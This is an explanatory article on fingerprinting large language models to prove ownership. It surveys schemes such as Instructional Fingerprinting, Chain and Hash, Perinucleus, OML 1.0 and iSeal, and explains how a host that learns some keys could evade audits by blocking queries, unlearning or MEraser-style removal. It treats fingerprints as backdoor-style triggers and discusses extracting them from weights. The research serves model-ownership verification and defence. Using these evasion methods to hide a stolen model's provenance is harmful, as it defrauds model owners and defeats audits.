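# Model fingerprinting when the host knows some of the fingerprint keys

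## What is a model fingerprint, and how does an owner check for one?

A language model fingerprint is a secret question paired with an answer that only one model is likely to give. The question is the key, and the expected answer is the response. The model's maker, called the owner, trains the pair into the model before sharing it. If the owner later suspects that an online service is running the model under another name, the owner can send the service the key and check whether it returns the expected response. The party running the service is the host, and the party sending keys is the verifier, usually the owner or someone acting for the owner.

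Owners want fingerprints because a large model is expensive to train but easy to copy. Meta's first LLaMA model took 2,048 high-end processors 23 days to train, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. Anyone who gets the finished files can run them, train them a little further and put the result online. Some licences allow only research use, but they are little help to an owner who cannot tell whose model a service is running.

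### Two cases from 2024

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on at least one benchmark. People guessed from the name and the prompt format that it came from the French company Mistral, but they couldn't be sure until Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his post, in which he wrote that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed "(and watermarked)" copy of an old model. He presumably meant a mark inside the model, which would make it a fingerprint. A company that puts different fingerprints in each customer's copy can also work out which customer's copy leaked.

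The other case was about credit. In late May a team that included two Stanford undergraduates announced Llama3-V, an image-reading model, and said $500 was enough to train a model better than GPT-4V. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), social media users then noticed that Llama3-V's structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

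Some of the best evidence against Llama3-V came from its answers. The MiniCPM developers had trained their model on unpublished scans of ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo. They tested several related models on about 1,000 of these images and posted the results in a Hugging Face thread that the user pzc163 had opened to accuse the Llama3-V project of theft. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical readings 87 per cent of the time, while no other pair of models overlapped at all. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 errors in common. The students behind Llama3-V apologised within days and said they had taken the model down, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*.

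The bamboo characters worked as a fingerprint, though nobody had planted them for that purpose. Llama3-V's files were also public for a while, so the accusers could compare code and settings. An owner who suspects a service that returns only text can't count on having an accidental fingerprint or public files.

### One fingerprint from start to finish

For example, an owner might pick the key "What should I plant beside a north-facing wall?" and the response "Rhubarb". Most models would suggest ferns or hostas, so "Rhubarb" is an unusual way to open the answer, though not an absurd one.

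To get the pair into the model, the owner has to change some of the probabilities the model computes. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where *blue* or *clear* is a likely next word and *refrigerator* is not. The software takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

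Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, write the recipe for fingerprints as follows. Given M pairs of a key x and a response y, adjust the weights θ so as to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the response y after the key x. If "Rhubarb" has a probability of 0.01 before training, it adds 4.6 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.95, it adds only 0.05. Owners usually mix ordinary text into the training to keep the model's other behaviour from changing. Security researchers call the same technique a backdoor attack.

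The owner then releases the weights to the public or gives them to a customer under contract. The host has the weights ("white-box" access), so it can read every probability, train the model further and change any setting. The verifier can only send text and get text back, through software that the host controls ("black-box" access).

Even comparing the weights would not always settle whether one model descends from another, because further training can change them a lot or hardly at all. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of various other models. Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 7B, was at a distance of 189, farther than the unrelated model Amber at 145. Another descendant was at 0.7.

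Some months later, the owner suspects a service of using the model and runs an audit, a single test of one service. The verifier sends n keys, including the garden question, and counts the responses that match. The audit succeeds if at least m responses match. An owner normally sets m below n because further training may have erased some of the fingerprints.

### What counts as a match

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, describe three matching rules. The strictest requires the answer to begin with the response. A looser rule accepts the response anywhere in the answer, and the loosest looks only for a keyword taken from it. Suppose the garden response were a little longer, "I would plant rhubarb", with "rhubarb" as the keyword:

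| Answer from the service | At the start | Anywhere | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would plant rhubarb, which copes with shade. | match | match | match |
| In that spot, I would plant rhubarb. | no | match | match |
| Most people choose ferns, but rhubarb does well. | no | no | match |
| Ferns and hostas are the safe choice. | no | no | no |

The strict rule reduces chance matches, where a model without the fingerprint happens to give the expected response. But it fails if a service opens every answer with "Certainly!", even though every fingerprint is intact. The keyword rule tolerates that addition and a good deal of rewording, but if the keyword is "rhubarb", it will also count a model without the fingerprint that lists rhubarb among six plants for shade.

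### Found fingerprints and watermarks

The rhubarb pair is an inserted fingerprint, because the owner changed the weights to create it. An owner can instead search an unmodified model for a question that it alone answers oddly. One such scheme, ProFLingo, looks for a string of characters that, when placed before a simple factual question, makes the model answer wrongly, for instance that the sun rises in the north. This doesn't reduce the model's quality, since the weights stay the same, but the search tends to produce gibberish, which a host can easily spot. Other methods train a classifier to tell models apart by the style of their answers, but Nasery, Contente and colleagues point out that these can only choose from a fixed list of models.

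People often confuse fingerprints with text watermarks. A fingerprint helps an owner tell whose model a service runs, while a watermark marks the output to help a reader tell whether a machine wrote it. In a well-known watermark design, the software uses a secret rule to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and nudges the model towards the green ones. Anyone who has the rule can count the green tokens in a text and judge whether there are more than chance would explain. A watermark can also serve as a fingerprint. One recent scheme trains a model to watermark its answers on a single subject, such as medicine, and uses that watermark to identify the model.

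### What a good fingerprint needs

Chance matches have to be rare, or audits will accuse the innocent. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues get a guarantee from randomness. If the owner secretly draws each response from k candidate tokens, any model without the fingerprint has at most a 1/k chance of giving the right one. For an audit that needs m matches out of n keys, with m above n/k, the probability of a false accusation is then at most

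exp(−(2/n)(m − n/k)²)

With k = 3, that comes to about 1.3 per cent for ten keys and eight required matches, and about 10⁻¹⁹ for a hundred keys and eighty required matches. The guarantee covers a one-token response at the start of the answer. Under the looser rules, a long answer is more likely to contain the response by chance, so the owner would have to measure how often other models match by chance.

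Keys should look like something a user would type, since the host sees every query and can refuse the strange ones. Researchers usually gauge strangeness by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens, the log-perplexity is

−(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

which is the average, over the tokens, of the negative logarithm of each one's probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity itself is the exponential of this. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. An ordinary gardening question scores low and a string of random tokens scores very high.

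Fingerprints must also preserve the model's utility, meaning its performance on ordinary tasks, usually measured as a benchmark average. This is harder with natural-looking keys. When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 1,024 fingerprints with random responses into Llama-3.1-8B, keys made of random tokens reduced utility the least, because they are so unlike anything in normal use. Their solution, Perinucleus sampling, keeps the natural-looking keys and uses responses that are uncommon but still sensible.

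Persistence is the share of fingerprints that still work after someone trains the model further on other data. Many hosts do this for innocent reasons, such as adapting the model to their customers.

Finally, an owner needs many fingerprints. More keys make an audit more reliable, as the two examples above show. Each audit also reveals its keys to the host, and Nasery, Hayase and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that each key becomes public and useless after one test. An owner who marks each customer's copy differently needs even more.

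### Two early schemes

Xu and colleagues describe Instructional Fingerprinting, their 2024 scheme, as the first for models that generate text. In most of their experiments, it uses ten keys that all have the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each key is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The training set consists of the ten fingerprints and fifty ordinary instructions. Fingerprinting a model with 13 billion weights took under a minute on one processor.

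The headline result, perfect persistence on all eleven models, comes from a version in which the verifier attaches a small private module to the suspect model and so needs its weights. If a service shows only answers, the owner has to rely on plain fine-tuning, with which the basic scheme kept 32 to 44 per cent of its fingerprints on ten of the eleven models. Xu and colleagues improved this by wrapping each key in a short dialogue that asks the model to decrypt a message, and by training on the response alone. Persistence then reached 100 per cent in eleven of twelve tests and 75 per cent in the other. In one of the twelve models, however, similar jumbles that were not keys triggered the response 36 per cent of the time.

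They also worried that a dishonest owner could choose a key so generic that many models give the expected response, and then claim to own them all. Their remedy is for owners to register their keys with a trusted third party when they release a model. They concede that setting up a fair third party may be harder than the verification itself.

Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft proposed Chain and Hash later in 2024, partly to do without that third party. The current version is Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without computing it or steer towards a chosen value. The owner writes a set Q of questions, which may be random tokens or natural but rare questions, and a list R of 256 short responses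 such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ the owner computes

j = Hash(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R) mod 256

where ‖ means joining texts end to end, and entry number j on the list becomes the response. Every response depends on the whole set of questions, so changing one word in one question reshuffles them all. The owner then fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The training adds random tokens around the questions and a variety of system prompts (a host's standing instructions, such as to talk like a pirate), so that the response comes through anyway.

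To claim a model, the owner reveals the questions, the list and the hash function, so that anyone can recompute the responses and check whether the service gives them. To prevent false claims, the scheme doesn't let the owner choose which response goes with which question. Someone who notices a quirk in another company's model therefore can't simply declare it a fingerprint, and the chance of matching all k questions by luck is at most (1/256)ᵏ. If two parties have both trained fingerprints into the same line of models, checking the earliest public version settles the dispute, because the later party's fingerprints will be missing from it.

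In an audit under this scheme, the owner asks a model ten questions and needs at least two answers to match the fingerprint. Russinovich and colleagues assume that a fingerprinted model gives the matching answer to each question 90 per cent of the time, and that any other model does so one time in 1,000, a rate higher than those they measured. Under these assumptions, the audit identifies a fingerprinted model more than 99.99 per cent of the time and wrongly flags another model about 4.5 times in 100,000.

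That low threshold weakens the protection against false claims. The probability (1/256)ᵏ is for matching every question, but a claimant needs to match only two in ten. If each set of questions has a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of passing on somebody else's model, a cheat who kept trying new sets in private could expect to find one that passes after about 22,000 attempts, which would take little compute. Claimants would therefore have to commit to their questions before the disputed model comes out, say by publishing a dated hash of them. That would bring back a light form of the registration that Xu and colleagues had in mind.

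Nasery, Contente and colleagues have since shown that a host can easily evade both schemes by tampering with the model's answers. An owner who proves a claim by publishing the questions also reveals them to every other host.

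## How does a host come to know some of the keys?

A host can learn keys when a model's owner publishes them to prove a claim. Keys can also leak through audits, court cases, dishonest verifiers and other hosts, and researchers have tried to extract them from the model's weights. How much a leak helps the host depends on what it can already do.

### What the host can do without any keys

A host needs to learn only a fingerprint's key, because it has the weights and controls every query and answer. If it learns the garden question, it can put the question to its own copy of the model and get "Rhubarb". *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weights already contain the link from key to response, so the owner has to keep secret which texts are keys.

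Nasery, Contente and colleagues limit the host in one way by assuming it can't run another model of the same quality. If it could, it might have the second model rephrase everything the first one wrote. They argue that having such a model would defeat the purpose of stealing one.

That answer is fair only for a host that treats all queries alike, so the limit protects less than it seems to. A host that knows some keys needs a second model only for the few queries that match them, and that model can be much weaker because ordinary users will hardly ever see its answers. A host with two differently fingerprinted copies of the same model already has a second model of equal quality. A host might also own a good general model and use the stolen one only for medical questions, for example, so a key about gardening would never reach the stolen model.

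Knowing which queries are keys helps the host a lot as long as the limit holds, because disguising answers then lowers their quality. If the limit fails altogether, the host can disguise every answer with little loss of quality, so keeping the keys secret hardly matters.

### Four levels of knowledge

At the first level, the host knows only the method. *CTCC* (2025) is designed against such a host, a thief who has no keys but may train the model further, merge it with another, cut parts out of it, and reformat or filter the queries. Nasery, Contente and colleagues likewise assume that the host can rerun the owner's algorithm but doesn't know the owner's random choices. Cheng and colleagues give the usual reason for assuming a public method, which is that security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret.

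At the second level, the host also knows what kind of text the keys are, though not the keys themselves. It can often learn this from the published method. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, for example, pick one of the 10,000 most common English words and prompt a Llama model to write a sentence starting with it. The resulting keys are 16 tokens long and rather bland. One begins "The world is full of beautiful things". Knowing this recipe helps the host only a little, because so many harmless queries look the same. Knowing the recipe for Instructional Fingerprinting helps much more, because every key ends with the word FINGERPRINT.

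At the third level, the host knows some exact pairs, and only the remaining keys are secret. Cheng and colleagues assume this, as do Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025) in *Training AI to be Loyal*. Oh and colleagues note that a host can easily remove fingerprints it knows by training against them. They add that a host trying to remove secret fingerprints doesn't know which queries to train on, unlike someone trying to remove a model's safety training, who knows which behaviour to attack.

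At the fourth level, a coalition of hosts holds several copies of a model, each with its own fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues consider this case, as do Nasery, Hayase and colleagues. The hosts can look for keys without knowing any in advance, by sending each query to all their copies and treating a disagreement as a sign of a key. A key stays hidden if all their copies respond to it in the same way.

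*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much some of this knowledge helps a host evade detection. Its fingerprints are found in the existing model rather than inserted into it. Each of 300 keys starts with the same sentence, which asks for a random word, and continues with a string of tokens chosen so that the model slightly prefers one word to another, such as one animal to another. An audit checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences. The researchers took descendants of Llama-3-8B that the audit had correctly identified and tried to make them evade it.

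| What the host knew | Share of models still identified |
|---|---|
| The general method | 96.7% |
| The method, the owner's search settings and the shared opening sentence | 16.7% |
| The exact keys and word pairs | 0% |

Surprisingly, the host in the middle row evaded most audits without having any exact keys. It made similar keys of its own and trained against them. Hu and colleagues say it knew more than a real attacker would, but every key starts with the same sentence, so a single leaked key would reveal that sentence. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sentence from that of the search settings. Hu and colleagues also give no utility figures for the altered models, so the evasion may have reduced their quality. The result is still a reason to avoid keys that share an obvious feature.

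### How exact keys get out

Every audit sends keys to the host. If the keys look natural, the host may not notice them among its other traffic, at least until the owner makes an accusation. It can then search its logs for queries the owner might have sent. The owner can't tell which of the keys it has sent are known to the host, so the worst-case assumption is that every tested key is public.

The damage from a leak depends on how the owner distributed the model. If every host downloaded the same weights, all the copies have the same fingerprints, and a key that one host learns may soon be useless against all the hosts. If each host received a copy with its own fingerprints, a leak from one host does much less harm to audits of the others.

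Proving a claim in public reveals more to the host than auditing quietly. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, note that an owner who goes to court may have to show at least one pair to the accused, who can pass it on to others. With Chain and Hash, the owner has to reveal far more than one pair, because checking even one response requires the entire list of questions. An owner could limit the loss by making several separate lists and revealing one per dispute.

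Hosts can also share the keys they learn, even if they are competitors. A host loses nothing by telling another which queries to watch for, and it may get other keys in return.

### Extracting fingerprints from the weights

The host might not need a leak if it could find the fingerprints in the weights. Xu and colleagues thought Instructional Fingerprinting was safe from this, because any sequence of tokens could be a key and nobody can try them all. They also tested the model with an empty prompt, and it didn't reveal its fingerprint.

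In *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages*, Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues got further by looking for the response instead of the key. Training a model to give a strange response makes the words of that response unusually likely to follow one another, even without the key. Their method, token forcing, searches for such sequences. They tried it on the six fingerprinted models that Xu and colleagues had released. Two models repeated the hidden response, which revealed it. Three others produced it with abnormally high probability and then produced random words. The last produced it with high probability but didn't repeat it. Searching one model took an hour and a half on a single processor.

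A host would find this harder than those results suggest. Most of the suspicious sequences were harmless leftovers from the model's original training, such as the opening of a JavaScript function. The host would have to pick out the fingerprint among them without already knowing that the answer is the Japanese word for hedgehog. Hoscilowicz and colleagues also say that the method doesn't work on every model or every kind of fingerprint.

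They tried several variants of the method, but none recovered a key or gave any clue to one. Their explanation is that the training mainly raises the probability of the response and has little effect on the probability of the key. This fits the earlier formula for fingerprint training, which includes only the probability of the response.

For Instructional Fingerprinting, however, a host may need to know only the response. All ten keys share it, so a host that knows it can defeat them all by blocking one word. Other schemes should be less vulnerable. In Chain and Hash, the responses are everyday phrases such as "Sure", which would not look suspicious. Perinucleus responses are usually only one token long, so there is no telltale sequence to find.

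Hoscilowicz and colleagues also built a defence. They trained the model so that, without the key, no word of the response was among the 100 most likely or the 100 least likely tokens. No extraction method known to them could then recover the response. They tested the defence on TinyLlama, a small model. Hiding a text in it by ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on the HellaSwag benchmark from 60.5 to 52.6 per cent. With the defence, the score was 55.1 per cent, so the drop seems to come from hiding the text and not from the defence.

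More recent work suggests that keys may not be entirely safe in the weights either. Khilar (2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) studied backdoors, where a secret phrase in the input changes how a model behaves. A statistic computed from the weights, without running the model, ranked one token of the secret phrase first in the vocabulary. In eight models trained with a penalty meant to hide this signal, the token no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one part of the weights.

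It isn't clear how far this carries over to fingerprints. If the keys are a thousand separate questions, they have no secret phrase in common, and a host that learned that one of them contains the word "mountains" would have learned little. Keys that all contain the same marker look more vulnerable. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues similarly think that earlier backdoor detectors, which mostly look for a phrase that affects many inputs, could find the keys of Instructional Fingerprinting.

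### The OML 1.0 licensing protocol

People can leak keys too, and the risk grows with the number of people who handle them. Cheng and colleagues work through this problem for OML 1.0, a scheme for sharing a model's weights while charging for its use. (OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal.) A central platform manages the licences, and verifiers, whom they call provers, check on the hosts:

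1. A host signs a licence, puts down a deposit and receives a fingerprinted copy of the model.
2. Whenever a user sends a query, the host forwards it to the platform. The platform records the query, for which the host will owe a fee, and returns a signed permission. Only then may the host run the model.
3. A verifier poses as an ordinary user, sends a key to the service and reports the answer to the platform.
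4. The platform looks for a permission for that key. If it finds one, the host has followed the rules and nothing happens. If there is none and the answer matches the response, the host has used the model without permission and pays a penalty. If the answer doesn't match, the platform concludes that the host answered with some other model.

The platform already knows which model the host has. It wants to find out whether the host reports every use.

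Suppose a host asks permission for a fraction α of its queries and can't tell which ones are keys. The probability that it happens to have permission for all n keys is

αⁿ

A host that reports a fraction α of its queries has a probability αⁿ of passing n checks. (Cheng and colleagues print this as 1 − αⁿ in one place, but their figures fit αⁿ.) A host that reports 90 per cent of its queries has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten checks, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 132. With 1,024 keys, the platform has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing a host that reports less than 98.6 per cent of its queries. With 8,192 keys, that threshold rises to 99.8 per cent.

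These figures count only keys that still work and that the host doesn't know. A host that recognises a key can avoid detection especially easily here. It asks for permission, pays for that one query and answers it truthfully. The platform then finds nothing wrong, and the host doesn't need to block the query or alter the model.

The basic analysis assumes that only the host may cheat, although the owner, the platform and the single verifier all have access to every pair. Even under this assumption, keys run out because the verifier can use each one only once. The checks continue until the platform catches the host or the licence ends.

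### When there are many verifiers

A single trusted verifier is a strong assumption for a system meant to be decentralised, so Cheng and colleagues also consider a pool of verifiers who may be dishonest. A dishonest verifier can give or sell keys to a host, or change the host's answer before reporting it so that it no longer matches the fingerprint. It can also frame an honest host by reporting a key and its correct response without contacting the service. The host looks guilty because it never saw the query and so there is no permission on record.

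Cheng and colleagues deal with this by assuming that at least one verifier is honest, that no two verifiers have the same keys, and that verifiers receive only the keys and not the responses.

Splitting the keys among verifiers limits how many a corrupt one can sell, but the platform can then rely only on the honest verifiers' share. Suppose ten verifiers divide 1,024 keys equally and nine sell theirs, leaving about 102 secret. A host that reports 98.6 per cent of its queries now has roughly a one-in-four chance of escaping, compared with less than one in a million when all the keys were secret. With the same certainty as before, the platform could catch only hosts that report less than about 87 per cent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner needs enough keys for the honest verifiers' share to be sufficient by itself.

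Withholding the responses is meant to prevent framing, but it works only if the verifier can't get them some other way. Anyone who has a key and the same copy of the model can get the response by entering the key as a prompt. The safeguard therefore makes sense when each host has a private copy with its own fingerprints, but not when the owner has published the weights.

The response also has to be hard to guess. The random English words that Cheng and colleagues used in their experiments meet this requirement. Perinucleus sampling, which a partly overlapping team developed later, usually draws the response from only three candidates. A verifier who has the original model can work out these candidates and will guess right one time in three. The protocol as described has no penalty for a wrong guess, so a dishonest verifier could keep trying with other keys. The platform could require ten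 matches out of ten, which a guesser would achieve about once in 59,000 attempts, but it would then use up at least ten keys to convict one host.

The platform might also cheat, for example by claiming that an ordinary answer from someone else's model is a fingerprint. Cheng and colleagues suggest using Chain and Hash to prevent this, but the platform would then have to reveal its whole list of questions to prove its case.

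## What can a host do with the keys it knows?

A host that knows some keys can compare every incoming query with a list of them. When the garden question arrives, the host withholds the model's answer and sends a different one. The easiest substitute is an answer written in advance, such as "Ferns and hostas do well there", which the service returns every time. The lookup takes almost no compute, and the verifier sees only a sensible answer that doesn't match the fingerprint.

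Ordinary users will rarely notice, because few will type a known key exactly. Very short keys are an exception. Nasery, Contente and colleagues describe FPEdit, a scheme that edits fingerprints directly into some of the model's weights. One of its keys is "ML CONFERENCE", with "NeurIPS" as the response. People do type phrases like that, so the host would need to give a decent answer without mentioning NeurIPS, one of the field's best-known conferences.

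### Near copies and paraphrases

An owner who suspects that a host keeps such a list can alter the key slightly. Chain and Hash allows this to some extent because it trains the model with random tokens, so the verifier can add a few stray tokens and still expect the response. This evades a host that checks for identical queries, but not one that searches each query for the question, which is hardly more work.

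A reworded key would be harder for the host to catch, but it may not help the owner. Russinovich and colleagues also train the model to give the original model's answers to questions close to the fingerprint's subject, such as Jupiter's weather when the fingerprint is about Jupiter's atmosphere. This keeps the fingerprint response out of ordinary conversations, but a reworded key will probably get an ordinary answer too, so the host has little reason to block it.

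EditMF gives the verifier more freedom to reword its keys. It teaches the model facts about invented novels, and each key is a question about who the protagonist of one of them is. Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested it with four paraphrases of each key and accepted a fingerprint if any of the four produced the right name. A host that knows the key can still easily detect the queries, because every paraphrase has to mention the invented author and novel, and no real user will ask about them.

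The garden question is harder to catch because it contains nothing rare. To catch "What will grow against a wall that gets no sun?", the host needs software that compares meanings, and that software will also catch questions from real gardeners. Suppose the rule for each known key catches one ordinary query in a million. With ten known keys, the host interferes with one ordinary query in 100,000. With 10,000 known keys, it interferes with about one in a hundred.

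A host can block only the keys it knows, so whether blocking defeats an audit depends on how many matches the owner requires. If the owner needs eight matches out of ten, a host that blocks three keys is certain to escape detection. If two out of ten are enough, as in Chain and Hash, the host has to block nine to be certain. If it blocks seven and each of the other three works 90 per cent of the time, the owner still gets at least two matches 97 per cent of the time. The owner can avoid the problem by sending only fresh keys, until they run out.

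### Refusing, or using another model

Refusing is simpler than finding a good substitute answer, and it works for reworded keys too. Nasery, Contente and colleagues count a refusal as a success for the host, because the fingerprint response doesn't appear. A real verifier would still learn something from a refusal, because it is odd for a service to give advice on every other part of the garden but decline to discuss the north-facing wall.

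The verifier can measure whether a service selectively refuses the keys by also sending an ordinary question of the same kind for each key. Suppose the service refuses all ten keys and answers all ten ordinary questions. If refusals were unrelated to the keys, the chance that ten refusals among the twenty questions would all fall on the keys would be 1 in 184,756. This result is strong evidence that the host recognises the keys, but it doesn't prove that the host runs the model, because anyone could have obtained a leaked or published list. It might still help persuade a court to order an inspection of the weights.

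Sending the query to another model avoids this giveaway, though any real user whose query is rerouted gets a somewhat worse answer. The verifier could look for a change in style or speed, since researchers have identified models by the time between their tokens. But one short answer gives the verifier little to measure, and a host can delay its replies.

### Training the model to forget

A host still has reasons to retrain the model, even with such easy options available. A list of blocked questions would look suspicious if a court inspected the host's software, and the list isn't part of the weights, so it wouldn't be included if the host passed only those on. Retraining might also damage fingerprints that the host hasn't discovered.

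A host can try to make the model forget the keys it knows, which researchers call machine unlearning. The simplest form reverses the owner's fingerprint training, so that the expected response to a known key becomes unlikely again.

A fingerprint that the model has been trained to forget may come back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it. *KUDA* (2026) cites work in which supposedly deleted information returned after further training on other data, or after someone stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. Hosts do both for ordinary reasons, so they might restore a fingerprint by accident. A host that knows the key can easily check for this by asking the model the same question again.

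Unlearning can also leave a trace, which *ForgetMark* (2026) uses as a fingerprint. The owner makes the model unlearn certain answers and later checks whether their probability is unusually low. A similar test might expose a host that has made a fingerprint response too unlikely. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that Perinucleus responses had an average probability of 0.014 before fingerprinting, so a service that samples its answers at random should sometimes give the expected response even without a fingerprint. The verifier would need about 210 answers without the expected response before the probability of this happening by chance fell below 5 per cent. It would also need to know how often unrelated models give those responses, and the test would not detect a host that restored the original probabilities.

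Unlearning can also damage other knowledge. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that uses legitimate deletion requests to damage the model's knowledge of something none of the requests mention. Such damage could hurt or help the host. Forgetting "Rhubarb" might spoil some other gardening advice, or it might weaken fingerprints the host has never seen.

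### Does forgetting one pair weaken the others?

Xiong and colleagues tested what happens when a fingerprint pair leaks from one lawsuit to a second host, and that host trains its copy of the model to forget the pair before the owner brings the next case. They used three published unlearning methods to make fingerprinted models forget a single pair, then measured how many fingerprints still worked.

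Xiong and colleagues compared their own scheme, iSeal, with Instructional Fingerprinting and an older scheme called WLM, in which a short trigger such as "cf" produces a fixed answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on 52,000 general instructions, Instructional Fingerprinting still verified 100 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Amber 7B, and WLM 73 to 76 per cent. But unlearning one pair made both schemes' verification rates drop sharply within the first few rounds, and Xiong and colleagues say that earlier methods fell to 0 per cent under their attacks. On the same four models, iSeal went from 100 to 99.8 per cent, averaged over five runs. The unlearning didn't reduce the models' performance on ordinary tasks, so the second host would have lost very little by doing it.

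The older schemes' collapse isn't surprising, because their fingerprints are so similar. A model that learns not to say "hedgehog" in Japanese after one jumbled key will probably stop saying it after the other nine. Xiong and colleagues also tested EditMark, which checks the answers to a series of maths questions together, so the whole check fails if the model forgets one. Another scheme, PlugAE, relies on a special token that a host can find in the vocabulary and remove.

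The iSeal paper also argues that even a large set of unrelated pairs would fail. Its evidence is a version of iSeal that uses AES, a standard cipher, in place of iSeal's own encoder. With the same amount of training, that version verified only 0 to 2 per cent of the time. But it had hardly learned any fingerprints, so the result can't show what happens when a model forgets one of many it has learned.

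It's unknown whether a host that knows some of the pairs in a scheme with thousands of separate ones, such as Perinucleus, could also remove the rest. The pairs have no common phrase or response, so making the model forget an odd sentence about mountains needn't affect one about proteins. But all the pairs depend on the same weights, and they all train the model to continue a bland sentence in an unusual way. A host that knew several hundred of them might be able to train that tendency out of the model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues also found that fingerprints were weaker on average when a model held more of them, and that weaker ones were more likely to disappear in further training. However, they tested persistence only against a host that didn't know the keys. A direct test would be to put a thousand unrelated pairs into a model, make it forget a hundred, and count how many of the other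 nine hundred still worked.

### MEraser: removing fingerprints without the keys

A host may be able to remove fingerprints without knowing any keys or responses, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did in *MEraser*. Fingerprint training usually creates unnaturally strong links between particular prompts and answers. Their method breaks these links by fine-tuning the model on mismatched prompts and answers, then repairs the damage to the model with a second round of fine-tuning on ordinary examples. The two rounds together used fewer than 1,000 examples.

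They tried it on Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain and Hash, and UTF, a scheme whose keys contain tokens that were rare in the model's original training data. Verification fell from 100 per cent to 0 in all nine combinations of three schemes and three models. The table gives each model's perplexity (lower is better) before and after the whole procedure.

| Fingerprint removed | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | AmberChat 7B |
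|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 4.80 → 7.31 | 4.09 → 6.87 | 4.26 → 9.10 |
| UTF | 9.31 → 4.48 | 5.01 → 4.12 | 7.62 → 5.01 |
| Chain and Hash | 6.71 → 4.65 | 5.11 → 4.00 | 9.10 → 4.91 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models recovered. For UTF and Chain and Hash, perplexity improved, probably because the fingerprint training had made it worse. Removing Instructional Fingerprinting raised perplexity by 50 to 114 per cent. But scores on ordinary benchmarks fell only slightly, so many hosts might accept the loss.

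Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 6,000 ordinary conversations was enough to remove all of Chain and Hash's fingerprints and all but 3 per cent of UTF's, while Instructional Fingerprinting kept all of its fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues had found that Chain and Hash survived heavy fine-tuning in most cases, so the result may depend on how each team trained the fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues think that many keys with one response are harder to remove than separate pairs. When the model was blended with another, however, Chain and Hash kept at least 60 per cent of its fingerprints in the reported blends, while the other two schemes lost all of theirs.

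A shared response helps fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning, but one leaked pair may then be enough to destroy them all. Separate responses should limit the damage from a leak, but ordinary training may erase them. Perinucleus may avoid this tradeoff, since most of the 1,024 separate pairs that Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put into a model survived fine-tuning. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test MEraser on Perinucleus.

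Hosts can also share the work of removing fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues used the original, unfingerprinted model to train a small add-on to the weights, then merged it into several fingerprinted copies. This removed the fingerprints completely in most cases, but in one case 37.5 per cent of UTF's fingerprints remained.

A host can also use the keys it knows to check whether the removal succeeded, which it couldn't tell without any keys. If it knows fifty keys out of a thousand and none of them works after the retraining, most of the others have probably stopped working too. That inference is weaker if the host trained against those fifty directly.

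### How iSeal works

iSeal tries to make a disclosed pair useless for the next dispute. It works as follows:

1. A registration authority picks a random secret encoding key of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). A hash function turns it into the settings of a small neural network, the encoder. The encoder stays outside the language model, so a host can't find it in the weights.
2. The authority chooses some ordinary texts, such as news items of about forty words. The encoder turns each one into a string of hexadecimal digits, which becomes the key of a fingerprint.
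3. The owner fine-tunes the model to answer each string with the original text in an error-corrected form. This form uses a Reed–Solomon code, which adds spare symbols to a message so that a decoder can repair mistakes. If n symbols become N, the decoder can repair up to (N − n)/2 wrong ones. A ten-symbol message sent as sixteen symbols can survive three errors.
4. In an audit, a judge encodes one of the texts, sends the string to the service and decodes the answer. The judge then compares the result with the original text using BLEU, a score based on the words and short phrases that two texts share. A score above a set threshold counts as a match. For the next dispute, the judge picks a different text.

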